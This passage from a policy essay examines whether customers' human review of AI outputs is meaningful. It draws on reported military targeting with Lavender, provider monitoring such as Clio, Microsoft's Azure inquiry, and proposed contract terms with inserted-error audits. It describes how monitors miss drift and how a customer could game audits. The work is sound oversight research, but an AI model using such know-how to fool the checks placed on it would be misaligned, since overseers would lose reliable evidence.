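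The officers said the military at first treated Lavender's results as suggestions. About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system was right about 90 percent of the time. Commanders then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male. Superiors also pressed for more targets, and lowering the score at which someone counted as a militant produced more.

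One officer spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would finish in about 206 hours, while spending ten minutes on each would take more than 6,000 hours. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and checking each person's sex would catch only the women among them.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition. The officers had firsthand knowledge but were anonymous, and their accounts don't establish how every unit worked. The military hasn't published its records that could confirm or refute those accounts. Time stamps and the share of names that officers rejected would be especially useful.

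If the officers' account is accurate, commanders looked at an accuracy figure and decided that proper checks were no longer worth the time, so tired, careless reviewers were only part of the problem. A 90 percent success rate may make that decision seem reasonable to a manager, but each error could kill an innocent person and their family.

A system used in this way might comply with both American providers' limits. An officer approved each name and a pilot dropped the bomb, so no autonomous weapon was involved. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare might not apply, depending on how its contract defined that phrase, and OpenAI's clause on independently directing autonomous weapons probably wouldn't either. OpenAI's clause on high-stakes decisions requires only that a person approve them when the rules demand it, and the officer gave that approval.

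The American military confirmed in 2026 that it was using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News. That assurance leaves unclear how much checking those people did before approving strikes.

### OpenAI's principles on meaningful judgment

OpenAI addresses token human approval much more directly in its principles for national security partnerships. It says human judgment over critical decisions must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". The company acknowledges that reviewers may defer to a system, lack the time to assess its output, or be unable to intervene. It promises to consider whether a system allows real judgment when a decision is made, and to help design tools that make review practical.

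The practice the Israeli officers described should fail this standard. A 20-second check of someone's sex does not let the reviewer judge independently whether that person is a fighter.

The principles still don't require a person to approve every strike. As under the Pentagon's directive, people may instead set the type of target, area, duration and other conditions in advance. OpenAI doesn't rule out targeting work, but says systems that automate large parts of it need heightened scrutiny. Its reviewers should consider how close the system is to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively.

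It is unclear how much this will change, for two reasons. OpenAI plans to apply the principles case by case and build up something like case law, but it promises to share the precedents only within the company. Outsiders won't be able to see whether it has ever turned down a targeting project. The principles also may not override the Pentagon contract, since OpenAI's November 2026 policy update preserved permissions in existing agreements.

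OpenAI also accepts that it may have limited visibility in sensitive settings, and proposes that government officials with the right access handle oversight. That is sensible, because an inspector general can demand classified records, which a software company can't do. OpenAI suggests audit logs to help these officials. For targeting, the logs would need to show how the officer reviewed each target, not just who approved it.

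### Lawful use as the standard term

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February 2026, according to press reports. In February 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. In April 2026, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported terms, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no right to veto lawful operations.

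A provider can still use terms like these to state what it wants, and an officer who cares about the rules may follow them. But these terms give the provider little to enforce. If the Pentagon decides that its oversight of a weapon is appropriate, the contract contains no stricter standard for judging that oversight.

The idea has also spread beyond the military. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the US government, proposed a contract clause that would let agencies use AI systems for any lawful purpose. The clause would also bar a system from refusing work because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

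There is a reasonable case for a common rule, since an agency that uses six models doesn't want to follow six usage policies, and a supplier's refusal could interrupt a service people depend on. But under such a clause, an agency deciding who gets disability payments could ignore a provider's requirement that a person review each denial. Applicants would then have less protection than a bank's customers, unless a law or the agency's own rules required the review.

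## How providers approve and monitor customers' use

A provider can check customers before giving them access, monitor their use afterwards, or both. OpenAI started with checks, replaced them with monitoring in 2022, and in 2026 expanded the list of customers who need its prior approval.

### OpenAI's application reviews

In 2021, according to its changelog, OpenAI set case-by-case requirements for the applications that developers could build on its models. Its guidelines listed uses it almost always approved and uses it disallowed, such as tools for generating tweets. That November, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for its programming interface, citing progress on safeguards, but developers still had to wait for approval of their applications. In October 2022, it let them launch as soon as they submitted an application, if they followed its policies. Two weeks later, it stopped requiring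 them to register applications.

OpenAI expected monitoring to prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less trouble at the start, according to the notice quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a thread on its developer forum. A spokesperson later said OpenAI had approved "the overwhelming majority of apps," according to a news story that The Verge linked to.

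That approval rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate. Most applications may have been harmless, or the reviewers may have been lenient. Developers with bad plans may also have decided not to apply because they expected a refusal, which would have been a reason to keep the review.

Review before launch catches forbidden purposes that the customer admits to, and products whose design makes careful use unlikely, before anyone is harmed. But it happens only once, and a lender whose loan officers sincerely plan to spend ten minutes on each file would pass. Monitoring continues after launch, so it can catch customers who lied about their purpose or found a new one. It can't catch loan officers who stop reading the files, because the traffic the provider monitors doesn't show whether they read them.

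OpenAI's 2026 policy again requires approval for a small group of customers. OpenAI already required it for national security and intelligence uses, and has now added law enforcement and platforms that give others direct access to its models. When OpenAI considers an exception to its rules, it looks at the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Reviewing only these customers is much more practical than reviewing every application, because there are far fewer police forces than app developers.

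However, approval only covers customers who apply for it. A detective who pastes witness statements into an ordinary ChatGPT account hasn't applied, so OpenAI still needs monitoring to find him. It also needs information about the customers it has approved. In its national security principles, OpenAI says it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership that repeatedly departs from them, and that it shouldn't deploy powerful systems where nobody suitable can oversee their use.

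### Anthropic's verification programs

Anthropic also checks some customers in advance. Its products block or limit certain outputs as the model produces them, including some about cybersecurity and biology. Customers with a legitimate need can apply to the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic may then adjust the safeguards for them. For example, a firm that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses might apply because the safeguards keep interrupting its work.

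Customers have a reason to apply for verification, because it gives them outputs they couldn't get before. The lender has no such reason, because it can already ask for 1,000 credit recommendations a day without applying. Anthropic could in principle give lenders a reason by having the model withhold recommendations to approve or deny credit until a lender had shown how its officers would review them. Lenders would object to the delay, and some would switch to a competitor.

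Even then, verification would only establish who the customer is and what it planned to do when it applied. Once verified, a security firm can still attack a network without the owner's permission, and a lender can still raise its officers' daily targets.

### What a provider can observe

To assess a loan application, the lender's software sends the provider a request containing its instructions and the applicant's bank statements, through an account the provider can match to a company. The provider can see the request, the model's response, when each was sent, and how many similar requests the account sends. From these, it can tell that the lender is asking for credit recommendations, and it would probably notice if the same account started sending résumés.

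When the lender has connected tools to the model, the provider also sees the model's calls to them. If the model calls a tool named "send denial letter" seconds after reading the file, that suggests nobody approved the denial. But the lender's software might hold the letter until an officer releases it.

The rest happens at the lender, so the provider doesn't see whether an officer opened the recommendation, how long the officer spent on it, whether they looked at the bank statements, what they decided, or what the lender told the applicant.

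A provider can sometimes use the timing of requests to judge how carefully officers review files. Suppose the software sends a file to the model only when an officer opens it. If 21 officers each spend ten minutes per file, 1,000 requests would arrive over a full working day, about one every 29 seconds. If one officer spends ten seconds per file, they would arrive in under three hours. But many lenders would process all the files overnight so that the recommendations are ready in the morning, and then the provider can't learn anything about review from the timing.

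If the lender also uses the model to write its denial letters, the provider could compare the letters with the recommendations and measure the time between them. A letter request ten seconds after every recommended denial would be strong evidence that the lender's review is only a formality. But Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session. It might be able to match them by applicants' names, but that would mean searching a bank's files for named individuals.

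A provider could also inspect the operator's code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from the code that runs it, without observing it at work. This could reveal that an engineer had removed the approval step. But the code belongs to the lender, so the provider may not have access to it, and inspecting it would not reveal that officers had stopped reading what they approve.

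### Where the view narrows

All of this assumes that the customer sends requests directly to the provider and that the provider stores them, which isn't true for many customers.

When a customer buys through a reseller, its account is with the reseller, so the provider may know less about who the customer is. The reseller may also understand the provider's rules less well than the provider does. Anthropic's published API usage statistics cover only traffic sent directly to Anthropic, so they leave out businesses that use Claude through another company's cloud.

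Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and responses after answering. The provider can still run an automated check while the model is answering, but it can't review past requests to see how a customer's use has changed. Hospitals and banks, whose use of a model most needs careful review, also have good reasons to want this arrangement.

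On classified networks, the provider may see none of the customer's use, as happened to Anthropic at the Pentagon. The exception is when the provider runs its own classifiers and has staff with security clearances there, as OpenAI does. If a customer downloads a model's weights, the provider doesn't even see how much the customer uses the model.

### How Clio summarizes usage

Providers that hold millions of conversations can't read them all, and most customers wouldn't want them to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses AI models to summarize usage without showing staff the conversations.

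Clio first has a model briefly describe each conversation, for example by its topic, and leave out private details. It then groups similar descriptions. Another model gives each group a title and a summary, again without private details. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any summary that still contains private information. An analyst might learn that many people ask for help debugging code, but not who they are.

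To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94 percent of them in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off some of these protections. It keeps small groups and lets a few authorized staff trace results back to accounts. It used this method to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, even though no single conversation broke the rules. A similar search could find a lender that has started screening job applicants. Anthropic runs these investigations on its chat product and some of its direct business traffic, but excludes certain customers, including trusted organizations with zero retention agreements.

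Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish what a user intends or what happens after a conversation. It also misses rare behavior, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Clio could miss a fast desk at one lender for both reasons.

The privacy protections aren't perfect either. Using a local copy of Clio, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an outsider could sometimes recover a person's medical details from Clio's summaries. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outside researchers in an August 2026 pilot. It reported that a third-party audit had failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues don't think the audit rules out their attack.

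### Measuring the shift from assistance to automation

Anthropic has used its privacy-preserving tools to estimate how much people delegate to its models. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's API. Claude classified each call based on its context, including the instructions and the conversation so far. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of the calls, and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible.

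Anthropic calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected a person where there wasn't one. But Anthropic also says that people may review an agent's work later, in ways the company can't see. The 73 percent figure could therefore overstate or understate human review, and it doesn't measure how careful that review was.

Anthropic can see much more in Claude Code, its own programming agent, because it can follow whole sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 did so in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

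Anthropic interprets this as people changing how they supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for programming, although people who use the tool for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

Anthropic's usage policy requires a person to review most high-risk recommendations, including all those about credit, before anyone acts on them. Review matters more for credit than for code, because a programmer can run the code, see that it fails and undo the change, while a loan officer who wrongly turns someone down usually doesn't find out.

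The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides conversations into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task; in augmentation, the user works on it with Claude, for example by revising a draft. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 percent of business use through its programming interface showed automation patterns, compared with about 50 percent on Claude.ai, its chat product.

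The trend since then is unclear. Augmentation on Claude.ai rose from 52 percent of conversations in November 2025 to 53 percent in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) also found a sharp fall in automation through the programming interface. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, so it may have little to do with how people work. Claude Code splits one job into many small requests, which makes the traffic hard to compare over time. The shares of two kinds of automated work, sales outreach and financial trading, at least doubled in three months.

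Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much Claude decides for itself. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than sessions in chat and Cowork, a product for delegating longer tasks. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat and Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code. A gap remained when the sessions used the same class of model. A lender that moves its staff from a chat window to an agent might therefore see them delegate more, even if the model is no better.

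None of these measures would identify the lender's fast desk, because the slow desk sends identical requests and a classifier would probably label both as automation. The 77 percent figure doesn't mean that 77 percent of business uses let the model make the final decision.

### Why most flagged customers may be innocent

Suppose a provider with 10,000 operators builds a detector for drift anyway, and 2 percent of those operators have drifted. The detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

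| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not drifted | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged operators, about 27 percent, have drifted. The detector is fairly accurate, but operators that haven't drifted outnumber those that have by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If the provider suspended every flagged operator, nearly three quarters of the suspensions would be mistakes, and some would interrupt work at hospitals.

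Catching more of the drifted operators would hardly help. Even if the detector caught all 200, only 29 percent of the operators it flagged would have drifted. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise that share to about 65 percent.

The 90 percent catch rate is also optimistic, because some kinds of drift don't change the traffic. Suppose that at 100 of the 200 drifted operators, the only change is that reviewers have stopped reading. The detector would flag those 100 only as often as innocent operators, so it would catch about five of them, along with 90 of the other 100. Only 16 percent of flagged operators would then have drifted, and the provider would miss more than half of the operators that had.

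Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain a lot of personal information. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit material. Given these errors, it was sensible that Anthropic didn't take automated enforcement action based on Clio's results alone.

A flag is more useful as a reason to ask questions. Suppose the provider asks all 670 flagged operators for evidence of their reviews, and this second check has the same error rates as the first but independent errors. About 162 of the drifted operators would fail it, along with about 25 of the others, so around 87 percent of those that failed both checks would have drifted. The second check needs evidence from inside the operator, such as review times, because another classifier run on the same traffic would probably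 make the same errors.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025, Microsoft investigated a customer without opening any of the customer's files. An Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek had linked Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, to several subscriptions on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. The AP also reported that the Israeli military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages.

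That May, Microsoft (2025) said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents, and found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms. The company added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' cloud services.

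On August 6, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published a more specific account, based on leaked documents and 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200 had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, and intelligence sources said the unit used them to plan air strikes. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, though it was unclear how much belonged to the unit. Microsoft said it had been unaware of any such surveillance. The Israeli military said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data.

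Microsoft opened a formal inquiry nine days later and hired the law firm Covington & Burling. The investigators reviewed Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the ministry's data. On September 25, Microsoft's president told employees that the evidence supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been allowed.

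Microsoft already had records of the storage, but it learned from the journalists what those records might mean. A bill for thousands of terabytes doesn't show whether the customer is storing backups or wiretapped calls. Smith acknowledged that the reporters' sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

But Microsoft may have been able to avoid some of its ignorance. +972 Magazine reported that Microsoft engineers had worked closely with the unit, and one intelligence source said it was "pretty clear" what the audio files were. Microsoft's headquarters later investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open about the ministry's use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), citing the Israeli newspaper Globes. The subsidiary's head stepped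 down in May 2026.

Nobody opened the data during the inquiry, so Microsoft never established what it contained and had to act on circumstantial evidence. Cutting off the services may not have ended the surveillance. The Decoder reports that, according to the Guardian's sources, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* announced stricter reviews before the company signs national security contracts. Microsoft also promised periodic reviews of how its policies apply when a project's scope changes, and described a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The periodic reviews are the best suited to detecting drift, because a review before signing would only have examined what the unit said it planned to do.

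Microsoft's employee channel is useful because people often know things that usage records don't show, but it covers only the company's own staff. At the lender, another loan officer is the most likely person to know that officers have stopped reading files. OpenAI says it offers a simple way to report misuse. The officer could use it, but would be reporting their own employer.

### Privacy and closer monitoring

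An AI provider could learn more by reading its customers' prompts, just as Microsoft could have learned more by opening the ministry's files. There are good reasons to limit both. A hospital's prompts contain patients' symptoms, and those patients never agreed to let a software company's staff read them. A lender's instructions may reveal how it judges borrowers, which its competitors would like to know, and the provider may become one of them if it starts selling a lending product. Stored conversations can also leak, or a court can order the provider to hand them over.

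Strict monitoring may also drive customers to download a model's weights and run them privately, where the provider can't enforce anything. A bank could do this to keep a provider from reading its files, but the customers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do it.

These drawbacks are worth accepting for some purposes. If a customer might be using a model to build a weapon or spy on a population, the evidence is likely to be in the prompts, and the harm could be severe. Automated screening, followed by human reading of a few flagged conversations, exposes much less private information than routine reading would. The case for monitoring is weaker when the aim is to detect new purposes, but a provider can usually spot these from a summary of an account's requests, without reading private documents such as bank statements.

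Reading a lender's files more closely is a poor way for a provider to find out whether people still review the model's recommendations, because the lender has that evidence. The provider needs figures such as the median time loan officers spend on a file and how often they overrule the model. These figures are much less private than the files, and the lender could report them without naming any applicant, though it would probably do so only if its contract required it.

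## Contract terms that make human review checkable

An AI provider can't see how long a lender's officers spend on each file, but its contract can require the lender to record and report that time. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* already require customers to answer reasonable requests for information about their compliance with the usage policy, including requests to verify how they use the service. Anthropic could therefore already ask a lender how its officers review recommended denials.

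The lender might have little to send, because the terms don't require it to record review times and nobody can reconstruct them afterward. If it has stored only a name and a click for each file, it can truthfully reply that a qualified officer approved every denial, and Anthropic still won't know whether the officer actually reviewed the files. A more useful contract would require the lender to create the evidence as it works.

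The duty is also more stable in the contract than in a separate policy. As TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* points out, a provider can change a separate policy on its own, while both sides normally have to agree to change a contract. When US government agencies buy through the reseller Carahsoft, Anthropic already attaches its service-specific terms to the order as they stood on the start date. A lender that has to pay for new logging software would have good reason to want similarly fixed terms.

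### Describing the workflow

The contract should describe the lender's use specifically enough that actual practice could contradict it. For example, it could say "An officer opens the applicant's bank statements before deciding," which would be false if officers approved every recommendation in ten seconds. "The model assists loan officers" is too vague because it would still be true in that case.

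The description should also include screenshots, the number of officers and their daily targets. If a lender lists 1,000 files a day and three officers, the provider can calculate that each file gets about 86 seconds and object before the first loan.

The lender should then give notice before it changes any of this. The notice requirement can cover a decision that may lead officers to gradually stop reading, such as raising the daily target, but it can't be used to detect whether they have stopped.

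Axon's Draft One, which drafts police reports, is an example of what can happen without such a clause. It is off by default for felonies and arrests, but an administrator can change that setting. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, quotes Axon executives as saying that agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions" and that most were using Draft One for all incidents.

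### Logs, caseload caps and audits

For each file, the lender's log should show when the officer opened it, which documents they opened, what they decided and when, and whether they followed the model's recommendation. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also recommends examining the quality of overrides and how often staff escalate cases, so an auditor should read some overrides as well as count them. The contract shouldn't set a minimum override rate, because officers could meet it by rejecting sound recommendations.

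Someone also has to be able to export the records. The digital rights group EFF (2025) investigated Draft One and found that police departments couldn't directly export a list of the reports written with it. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they couldn't produce such a list. Axon was tracking the same information internally, and exported it for a Colorado department that asked. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) now describes a usage report covering all officers and an option, off by default, to keep original drafts. The software also logs when an officer who is blocked from drafting a report changes the incident type to get around the block. A lender's log should record similar workarounds.

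Review times are easy to fake, since an officer can leave a file open without reading it. A cap on cases per reviewer is harder to get around. If no officer may decide more than 48 files in an eight-hour day, officers have at least ten minutes per file on average, and a lender with 1,000 files a day needs 21 officers. The cap doesn't ensure that officers read the files, but it removes most of the lender's reason to hurry them, because an officer who works faster still can't decide more than 48 files a day. The drawback is that some files need only one minute, which a weekly average would accommodate better than a daily limit.

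An auditor can check whether the logs are accurate by comparing them with payroll records and talking to officers without their managers present. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 lets customers request, once a year, an independent auditor's report on OpenAI's own security. The lender could give its provider a similar report on human review. The auditor would examine the loan files and share only the findings with the provider.

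### Passing the duties down the chain

A lender often gets a model through another company's loan software, so the provider may have no contract with the lender. A flow-down clause obliges the company in the middle to impose the provider's restrictions on its own customers. xAI, for example, requires its customers to include an acceptable use policy in their agreements with end users. Anthropic (2024) required customers using Claude through Google's Vertex AI platform to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their users complied. Anthropic received data on the volume of use there, but not the content.

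These clauses pass down the rules but include no duty to keep evidence. Databricks, which resells OpenAI's models, goes further in its *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements*. Customers must restrict chat applications to a topic. If people outside the customer's organization can use an application, the customer must either verify them with multi-factor authentication or log their user IDs or IP addresses. Customers must also have a person review any code before using it in production.

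An auditor could check the ID logs in minutes. The code review rule has the same weakness as the usage policies, because Databricks doesn't say what the reviewer has to do or record. The list also doesn't mention credit. For loan software, the flow-down clause should cover the logs, tests and audits as well as the prohibitions, and let the provider enforce them directly against the lender.

### Remedies short of suspension

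Both big providers can already end the contract if a customer doesn't fix a material breach within 30 days of notice. Anthropic can suspend access sooner if it reasonably believes that a customer is violating the policy, and says it will try to restore access once the customer fixes the problem.

As a useful intermediate step, OpenAI's agreement lets it ask a customer to suspend the account of an end user who breaks the rules. OpenAI suspends the account itself only if the customer fails to act promptly. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), API customers who disabled or ignored its safety features also face a financial penalty, because they lose OpenAI's promise to cover certain intellectual property claims.

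Neither step suits a lender whose whole department has stopped reading. Suspending the lender overnight could leave hundreds of applicants waiting, so the provider may prefer to do nothing. A better remedy would be to remove the recommendation and keep the summary, so that officers have to reach their own decisions. The provider could enforce this by having the model decline to make credit recommendations for that lender's account.

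### Draft terms for the lender

For the lender with 1,000 applications a day, the terms could fit on a page:

1. The lender will use the model only to recommend whether to approve personal loans. An officer will read each file and decide, using the screens in the attached workflow.
2. The lender will give 30 days' notice before it changes those screens, raises a daily target, or lets another department use the model.
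3. For each file, the lender will record who decided, which documents they opened, when they started and finished, and whether they followed the recommendation. It will keep these records for two years and send the provider monthly totals without applicants' names.
4. No officer will decide more than 48 files in an eight-hour day, or be penalized for disagreeing with the model in good faith.
5. Each quarter, an independent auditor will secretly insert 20 wrong recommendations and 20 sound ones. Officers must catch at least 14 of the wrong ones and reverse no more than three of the sound ones.
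6. Once a year, and after any failed test, the auditor may inspect the records and interview officers in private. The provider will receive the findings but no loan files.
7. Any company that supplies the model to the lender must include these terms in its own contract, and the provider may enforce them directly.
8. After a failed test, the lender has 30 days to correct the problem and take another. If it fails again, officers will work without recommendations until they pass on practice files. The provider may suspend the service if the lender refuses a test or falsifies records.

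The numbers are open to negotiation. A mortgage lender might need a much lower cap than 48, and a lender making $200 loans might justify a higher one.

### The inserted-error test

The fifth term matters most because it measures whether reviewers catch errors, while the logs show only that they had the chance to. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a test of this kind, in which an organization discreetly adds mistakes to the AI assistance its staff receive.

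Suppose the lender's officers catch 80 percent of wrong recommendations. The chance that they catch exactly *k* of the 20 is the number of ways to choose *k* files from 20, times 0.8 to the power *k*, times 0.2 to the power 20 − *k*. The most likely result is 16 files, which has a chance of about 22 percent. The chances for 14 through 20 add up to about 91 percent, which is how often these officers would pass.

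| Share of errors officers really catch | Chance of catching at least 14 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 91% |
| 70% | 61% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 0.6% |

The test separates good review from token review well, but it is much less reliable for review of middling quality. Officers who catch 60 percent of errors pass one time in four. With four tests a year, even a team that catches 80 percent has about a 30 percent chance of failing at least once, so a single failure shouldn't lead to suspension. The same team would fail two tests in a row less than 1 percent of the time.

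The result describes the department but is weak evidence about any one officer, who would see about one wrong recommendation per test. Airports have much better data on individuals, because many project images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener notices. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million such events from 728 screeners at a European airport.

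They found that a screener's score needed about 100 events to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the formula they used, 20 events would give only about 0.32. They recommend at least 0.8 for scores that have consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. The lender therefore shouldn't discipline an officer over one quarterly test.

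The airport data also suggest that reviewers who catch more inserted errors tend to catch more real ones. Screeners who scored higher on the projected images were more likely to find real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected items than of the smuggled ones, so a lender that catches 80 percent of inserted errors may well catch less than 80 percent of the model's own.

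### How a lender could game the test

The easiest way for the lender to cheat is to warn its officers. The auditor should choose the dates, submit the files through the lender's normal intake, and tell as few managers as possible. Officers would find it hard to spot forty files by chance among the roughly 60,000 the lender handles in a quarter. The lender could also send suspicious files to its best officers, so the auditor needs to check that the software assigned the files at random.

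The test includes 20 sound recommendations so that officers can't pass by rejecting nearly everything. An officer who wrongly reverses 5 percent of sound recommendations has about a 98 percent chance of staying within the limit of three. If that officer also catches 80 percent of errors, the chance of passing both parts is about 90 percent. The 20 errors should include unjustified approvals, because otherwise an officer could do well by doubting every denial.

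Errors that look artificial make the test too easy. An officer could spot Draft One's planted sentences, such as one about highly trained squirrels running a spy network, just by skimming. Even so, Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that most agencies wouldn't use this check.

Airports have the same problem. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) warns that threat image projection may be less effective when the images look artificial. Buser and colleagues report that screeners at one airport considered roughly a third of the images unrealistic.

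The lender's auditor should build the test files around mistakes the model has really made, such as missing a second income or counting a repaid debt. Experienced officers should try the files first, with no time limit, and the auditor should drop any error they can't find. The auditor should also replace the files regularly, because officers will talk about them.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with experiments on whether oversight works, and notes that such experiments need people who know how to run user studies. It also finds no clear answer on how often to repeat an assessment. Quarterly testing is therefore a guess, but a reasonable one, because careless review could become a habit if tests were a year apart.

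### Keeping inserted errors away from real people

The safest test files describe applicants who don't exist. The auditor can make them by changing the names and other details in closed files. Each test file needs a code, hidden from officers, that stops the lender's other systems from sending a letter, paying out money or reporting to a credit agency. The auditor should try the code on one file before inserting the rest.

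If the auditor instead changes the recommendation on a real application, the software has to hold the officer's decision, restore the original recommendation and send the file to a second officer. Similarly, when an airport screener spots a projected image of a gun, the system reveals the test, and the screener has to examine the bag again without the image. Fictitious applicants are still better for a lender, because a software failure then can't make a real person lose a loan.

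Hospitals need more caution, because a fictitious patient in an emergency queue takes a doctor's time away from a real one, and a wrong dose that the hold fails to stop could kill someone. For urgent care, practice cases outside the live system would be better, even though doctors who know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual.

Like airport screeners, officers should know that tests take place, even if they don't know when. The auditor's software can insert the deliberately bad advice, so the provider's model doesn't have to produce it.

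### Export checks and open-model licenses

Export controls relied on declared use long before AI companies did. A foreign buyer of sensitive equipment may have to sign an end-use certificate, which names the user and the purpose and usually includes a promise not to pass the item on without permission. The exporting government can then visit the buyer to check.

Such visits have covered only a small share of exports. In a 2004 report, the US Government Accountability Office found that the Commerce Department had done post-shipment checks on 428 of the licenses it approved for "countries of concern" in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, or about 6 percent. During those checks, officials often didn't verify that the buyer was following the license conditions, and some buyers didn't know what the conditions were. The figures are old, but a provider could easily repeat the mistake by sending an auditor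 who confirms that loan officers exist but doesn't check whether the customer is following the contract's conditions.

China also restricted access to the sites. In October 2022, the Commerce Department said that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, it would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to the company harder. After another 60 days, the company could face much stricter licensing requirements. More checks then took place in China, and in August 2023 the department removed 33 organizations from the list, 27 of them Chinese, after verifying them. The lender's contract needs a similar rule, because an audit right is worth little without a penalty for refusing an audit.

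An inspector can see whether a machine tool is in the declared factory. A visitor to the lender would see officers at their desks but couldn't tell whether they were reading, so the provider has to rely on the logs and inserted errors to find out.

Behavioral-use licenses for open models let anyone download a model but forbid certain uses, with no inspection to check compliance. The CreativeML Open RAIL-M license, released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, bans "fully automated decision making that adversely impacts an individual's legal rights". It also has a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who passes the model on to include the same restrictions as an enforceable term.

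Klyman reports that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 license. Open developers banned more uses on average than closed ones, 24.5 compared with 20. Klyman suggests this may be partly because a ban has fewer downsides for a developer who can't enforce it against individual users. The license restrictions may not reach other software that uses the model's output, such as a lender's decision system. Hugging Face and GitHub have had trouble enforcing even their own rules across thousands of models.

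Careful companies may follow these licenses anyway, but the developer receives no logs and has no right to visit, so it can't tell whether a lender follows the license.

### Small customers, large customers and rivals

Small customers mostly accept standard terms without reading them, so a duty that depends on someone reading the contract will fail. Providers and software companies can build much of that duty into the product, with logging and caseload limits on by default. Draft One's history suggests that optional safeguards don't last. The inserted-error test also works at a fairly small scale. For a lender with 20 applications a day, 40 test files would be about 3 percent of a quarter's work, close to the 2.9 percent of bags with projected items in the airport study. A lender with one application a day would need a simpler check, such as a yearly test on practice files.

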